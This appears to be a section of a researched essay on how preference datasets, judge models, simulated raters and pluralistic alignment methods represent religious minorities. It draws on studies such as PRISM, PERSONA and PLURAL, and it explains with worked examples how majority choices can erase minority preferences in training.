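Kirk and colleagues also tested how much the choice of raters matters by letting small panels pick a favourite model and calculating how well it would suit everyone else. Panels of 100 White Americans seemed to choose better for the population as a whole than representative panels did, but non-White Americans were worse off. The same could happen to a religious minority, although the study did not divide the panels by religion. Even the most popular model in the American sample had at most a 45% chance of being a person's favourite among the four they saw.

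Meta's Community Alignment dataset, which Zhang and colleagues built in 2025, is much larger. It has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, two thirds of them in languages other than English. The published breakdowns cover age, gender, ethnicity, education and politics, but not religion. For India, the ethnic categories are Indo-Aryan, Dravidian and "other", so a sample could match the population's ethnic proportions and still include very few Muslims. None of the five countries is in Africa or the Middle East.

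Practical problems narrowed the sample further. Raters needed some English to follow the instructions, and about 82% of those in India had at least a degree or similar qualification. Many people over 55 could use the rating software only with help over a video call. Older and less educated people are more religious in many countries, so these obstacles probably produced a sample less religious than the populations it was drawn from.

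### The answers on offer

Raters can only choose among the answers they see. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would like an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model writes only secular answers, the ratings can't show who would have preferred a faith-based one.

To find out how often this happens, they surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries. For each everyday prompt, people chose among an ordinary answer from the model Llama 3.3 and three answers that the researchers had prepared to express different values. Most of the prompts tested one of the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map. The researchers then scored what 21 models wrote in response to the same prompts. In English, nearly all the models' answers were on the secular-rational and self-expressive side, and they matched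 the preferences of only 41% of people. (In Hindi, some models gave more traditional answers.)

The 41% may be too low, because the main analysis leaves out every case in which someone preferred the ordinary Llama answer to all three prepared ones. In those cases, a model's usual style satisfied people.

Most preference datasets get their candidate answers by sampling independently from one or more models. On average, only 15% of sets of four answers sampled this way contained a traditional one. When researchers asked a single model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", the share rose to 60%.

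They also tested what a model can learn from each kind of set. GPT-4o picked the most traditional candidate each time, and the researchers trained Llama models on those choices. The table shows how often the trained version of the smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave a more traditional answer than the original. A result of 50% means it learned nothing.

| Source of the candidates | More traditional than the original |
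|---|---|
| One model, sampled repeatedly | 49% |
| 21 models | 56% |
| One model, asked for diverse values | 81% |

This result weakens one defence of secular default answers, that they reflect what raters chose. If all four answers on offer are secular, a believer who has to pick one is recorded as preferring a secular answer. But "traditional" here also covers family ties, national pride and respect for authority, so the test doesn't isolate religion. The researchers also trained the models themselves, so the test shows what common methods can miss, but not how any company's product came to give the answers it does.

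### Written principles and public consultations

Written principles can leave religion out too, as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude largely do. Wingate and colleagues suggest that companies adopt explicit, defensible policies on religion instead of leaving the matter to chance. Such a policy would have to settle, for instance, whether a model that recommends a therapist to a grieving user should also mention clergy.

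AI companies have asked the public what principles their models should follow. In Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI (2023), about 1,000 Americans helped draft principles for a model. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide, whose views largely agreed with OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI changed the document in places where they didn't. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals, adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents such exercises as one way it will keep revising the document.

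Broad agreement is weak evidence that small groups agree. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 participants belong to a small religion and all 30 reject a proposed rule on religious advice, while 90% of the others accept it. Overall approval is still 87%, so the rule looks uncontroversial. OpenAI published the survey data, which outside researchers could check for such cases only if the data identify participants' religions.

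A consultation also leaves the decision with the company. Kirk and colleagues call this kind of participation, including their own project, "thin", because the people who give feedback have no power over what deployed models do and rarely share in the profits.

Religious groups have taken part more directly in evaluation. Wingate and colleagues asked partner organisations to write questions that did not mention religion but to which their traditions were relevant. The questions from Judaism were about workplace dress codes, whom to marry and the death of a loved one. A benchmark like this affects a model's behaviour only if a company decides to improve the model's score.

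### Models as judges

Increasingly, another model applies the written principles to very large numbers of answers. If the principle is to respect the user's beliefs, this judge model has to work out what respect requires when a Hindu asks about cremation or a Catholic about divorce. Its ratings reflect partly the views of the people who wrote the principle and partly what the judge learned in its own training, and having the same judge rate more answers does not add other outlooks.

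For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo sort participants' descriptions of their ethnicity, and two of the researchers then checked the labels by hand. When participants had written only "American", the model sometimes labelled them White. It would be just as easy to make a similar assumption about religion, such as treating every Arab participant as Muslim, and the mistake would be harder to spot if nobody checked the labels.

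Judges can be fairly accurate when the question is narrow. The judge in Zhang and colleagues' training experiments agreed with human labels 86% of the time on which of two answers was more secular, and 78% of the time on which was more self-expressive. Deciding which answer is better is harder because there is no agreed label to check against. A judge with no instructions about whose preferences to apply will presumably use its default ones, which earlier studies found to be closer to those of Protestant northern Europeans than to those of Egyptians. Models from different companies also gave unequal encouragement to people who were changing religion, so the choice of judge could affect which religions a new model favors.

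Safety training seems to lower the belief in God that some small models express, and Kim and colleagues argue that this matters for efforts to serve people with different values. If such a model were used to judge another model's answers during training, it might mark down those that assume God exists and so pass the shift on to that model. This is untested speculation.

Researchers could use PRISM to test whether a judge predicts the choices of the dataset's 487 Christians as well as it predicts those of the 762 people without a religion. The 31 Muslims are too few for a reliable comparison.

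### Simulated raters

Developers who want more than one outlook can give the judge different personas. Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) built a public test set this way in *PERSONA*, using 1,586 synthetic Americans. They took traits such as age, sex and occupation from census files and filled in the others with statistical procedures and GPT-4. Religion is one of 33 attributes, along with political views, personality scores and quirks. One example persona is a ten-year-old Protestant girl who hums while she concentrates.

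The dataset contains 317,200 pairs of answers to 3,868 mostly controversial questions from PRISM. For each pair, GPT-4 answers the question without a persona and then rewrites its answer to suit one. The rewritten answer is assumed to be the one the persona prefers. When GPT-4 played the personas and compared the two answers, it chose the rewritten answer 96% of the time. GPT-4 therefore both wrote and judged the answers, without input from people who resemble the personas.

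Castricato and colleagues had 80 people check the results. Each read one of 20 personas and chose the answers they thought that person would prefer. GPT-4's agreement with them mostly fell between 0.6 and 0.8, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the participants were imitating the personas too, so an atheist and GPT-4 could agree about what a Baptist would like and both be wrong. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson found that simulated members of a group often sound more like outsiders' imitations than like real members, and Castricato and colleagues' check can't detect that error.

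The personas are useful for comparing methods of adapting a model to individual users under identical conditions, which is mainly what Castricato and colleagues intended. They acknowledge that the simulated feedback may differ from real preferences, and that GPT-4 may simulate Americans better than it simulates other people.

### How 35% of a group can disappear

Suppose 1,000 people with similar profiles compare two answers to a question about coping with guilt. Answer A suggests therapy, and answer B suggests confession and prayer. Of the 1,000 people, 650 prefer A and 350 prefer B. A developer replaces them with 1,000 simulated raters, each of which returns the most likely choice for its persona, so all 1,000 choose A. Each choice is the best available guess, and 65% of them match the real person's preference, but the feedback no longer shows that anyone prefers B.

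In a common method, a reward model gives each answer a score, r, and converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The gap that best fits the real ratings is ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62. No finite gap fits the simulated ratings exactly, because the formula reaches 100% only at infinity, so training keeps widening the gap until something else stops it.

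Even with real ratings, the model may lose B, because direct preference optimisation (DPO) can turn a modest majority among raters into near-certainty in the model. But a developer who has the real ratings can still choose another method. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) lists several that give priority to the group a model serves worst, though none of them can protect a group already missing from the data.

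The same error can also change which answer wins. Suppose the simulated raters represent two groups of different sizes and correctly reproduce each group's most common choice.

| Raters | Prefer A | Prefer B |
|---|---|---|
| Larger group, real (600 people) | 390 | 210 |
| Smaller group, real (400 people) | 80 | 320 |
| Both groups, real | 470 | 530 |
| Both groups, simulated | 600 | 400 |

Most real people prefer B, but most simulated people prefer A. A developer who checked only each group's favourite would miss this error, because the simulation gets those right.

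Asking each simulated rater for a percentage and keeping those percentages would preserve the 35% if the model's estimates were good, but it would not show which members of the group prefer B.

The arithmetic is certain if simulated raters always return the most common choice, and some models, such as the version of Tulu that Ziaei trained on survey answers, come close to doing so. But we lack evidence that this has happened in a deployed model. To show that it has, a researcher would have to know that a company used simulated raters, see the raters' choices, and compare them with real people's. Ryan et al. and Lyman et al. studied how later training shifts models' opinions, but they didn't connect the shifts to simulated raters.

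### Feedback built from survey answers

A developer could keep the 35% by starting from what individual people have said. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) did this with the joint data of the WVS and the European Values Study, which cover 92 countries. They took 100 people from each of 20 countries, including China, India, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Russia and Zimbabwe. Three language models turned each person's survey answers into everyday dilemmas, each with an answer the person would supposedly prefer and one they would reject. This produced about 500,000 examples.

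Belief in God is largely missing from the survey questions that Agarwal and colleagues kept. They sorted the survey's 59 groups of questions using a scheme from the psychologist Milton Rokeach, which distinguishes "prescriptive" beliefs about how people ought to behave, "descriptive" beliefs about how the world is, and "primitive" beliefs, which are foundational and often based on faith. Their example of a primitive belief is belief in God. They kept only questions with a prescriptive side, which left 41 groups. They argue that descriptive and primitive beliefs don't indicate what an AI should recommend.

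That is a reasonable way to separate values from facts, but it suits secular ethics better than religious ethics. If a believer thinks lying is wrong because God forbids it, the belief about God is part of the reason for the advice. Religion can still enter indirectly, for example through people's views on what children should learn at home. A model trained on these examples might learn that many Zimbabweans want obedient children without learning that some of them want this for religious reasons.

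The method also assumes that people want an assistant to share their values, though a devout person may well want a chatbot to stay out of religion. The instructions told the language models to "take sides" and not to seem neutral, so nobody in the dataset can prefer a balanced answer. Kirk and colleagues asked their participants to rate the importance of different qualities in a model from 0 to 100. Factual, fluent and helpful answers averaged between 86 and 89, while reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54, with wide disagreement.

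The examples preserved much of the variety in the survey answers. A simple classifier correctly identified which of five countries a person came from 78% of the time using their examples, compared with 89% using their original survey answers and 20% by chance. People within each country also differed about as much in their examples as in their survey answers.

Much of the difference between countries then disappeared in training. Agarwal and colleagues used DPO to train a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B for each of the five countries and scored the models' advice on nine cultural dimensions. Training reduced the average gap between the models' scores and the national ones by between 16% for Japan and 28% for India, but the models kept only about 18% of the variation between countries. Training them to imitate the preferred answers, without comparing those answers with rejected ones, kept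 30%. This is direct evidence that preference training can discard differences present in its data, although the evidence covers only small research models.

In a blind test, people in India picked the trained model's answer over the original model's as more typical of their country's values 72% of the time, and people in Japan did so 71% of the time. In Brazil the figure was 58%, which could be chance. The researchers couldn't find enough participants in Malaysia or Zimbabwe, so the test left out the study's only Muslim-majority country and its only African one.

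### What a model might owe a divided population

Even perfect feedback would not settle how a model should handle disagreement. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024), as summarised by Agarwal and colleagues, distinguishes three approaches. A model can present a range of reasonable views, adopt a particular view when a user asks for it, or give answers in the same proportions as a population does.

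If a user asks "What happens after we die?", a model that presents a range of views would explain that some people expect resurrection and judgement, others rebirth, and others nothing at all. This treats the user as able to decide, and it suits cases where the user's religion is unknown. But somebody has to choose which views are reasonable and prominent enough to include. A short answer will usually leave out African traditional religions and Chinese folk religion, and a long one may not help someone who has just lost a parent.

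One approach is to have the model adopt a view on request, for example by answering as a Theravada Buddhist teacher might. The user chooses the view, and the company doesn't have to rank religions. This works only if the model has learned the tradition's views and not just its vocabulary. In tests by Shankar and colleagues, small models changed little except the vocabulary. The approach also helps only users who know to ask.

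If 65% of a population holds a view, a model that matches that population would express the view in about 65 of every 100 conversations. Simulated surveys need this, but it makes little sense for advice, because a grieving user would get a view of the afterlife chosen at random. The developer also has to choose which population the model should match. A Muslim in India, for example, belongs to a minority nationally, to the majority in some districts, and to a worldwide community of nearly two billion.

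These aims can conflict even when a model is accurate. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a model risks stereotyping users if it assumes they share their country's typical values, and erasing real differences if it ignores those values. The better choice depends on the task. A survey simulator should match the population, and an adviser could present a range of views first, then answer from one tradition if the user asks. Developers would need to keep feedback for the two tasks separate, because rating criteria that reward tactful advice can penalise an accurate portrayal of an intolerant person.

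### What a model should say as itself

Companies have good reasons to be reticent about religion, besides the risk of seeming to proselytise. A single assistant serves people of every faith and none, and religious questions have no answer that all of them would accept. A company also gains great influence if it tells hundreds of millions of people, through its product, whether God exists.

However, Kirk and colleagues found that raters tended to give lower scores when a model said that, as an AI, it had no personal opinions, and even lower scores when it refused to discuss the topic. Training on such ratings would push a model towards taking positions, but that doesn't show the model should take them, because, as Kirk and colleagues note, people's preferences can conflict with their own interests or with other people's.

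The argument that a secular default is not neutral is strongest against advice that names therapists but no clergy. It is weaker when the model declines to say whether there is an afterlife, since declining favours neither the believer nor the atheist. A company can therefore keep its model from endorsing any religion and still have it mention a mosque or a church where it would mention a counsellor.

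Better simulation wouldn't settle whose views should shape an assistant's advice. If 65% of a population believes in hell, an accurate model will report the figure and speak convincingly as one of the believers when asked. That accuracy doesn't determine whether it should tell a frightened user that hell exists. The same is true of moral questions. Agarwal and colleagues' data include arguments that men have more right to a job than women, written on behalf of people who said so in the survey. Those arguments belong in the training of a model that simulates such people, but using them to train an assistant's own advice needs a separate justification, which survey data can't supply.
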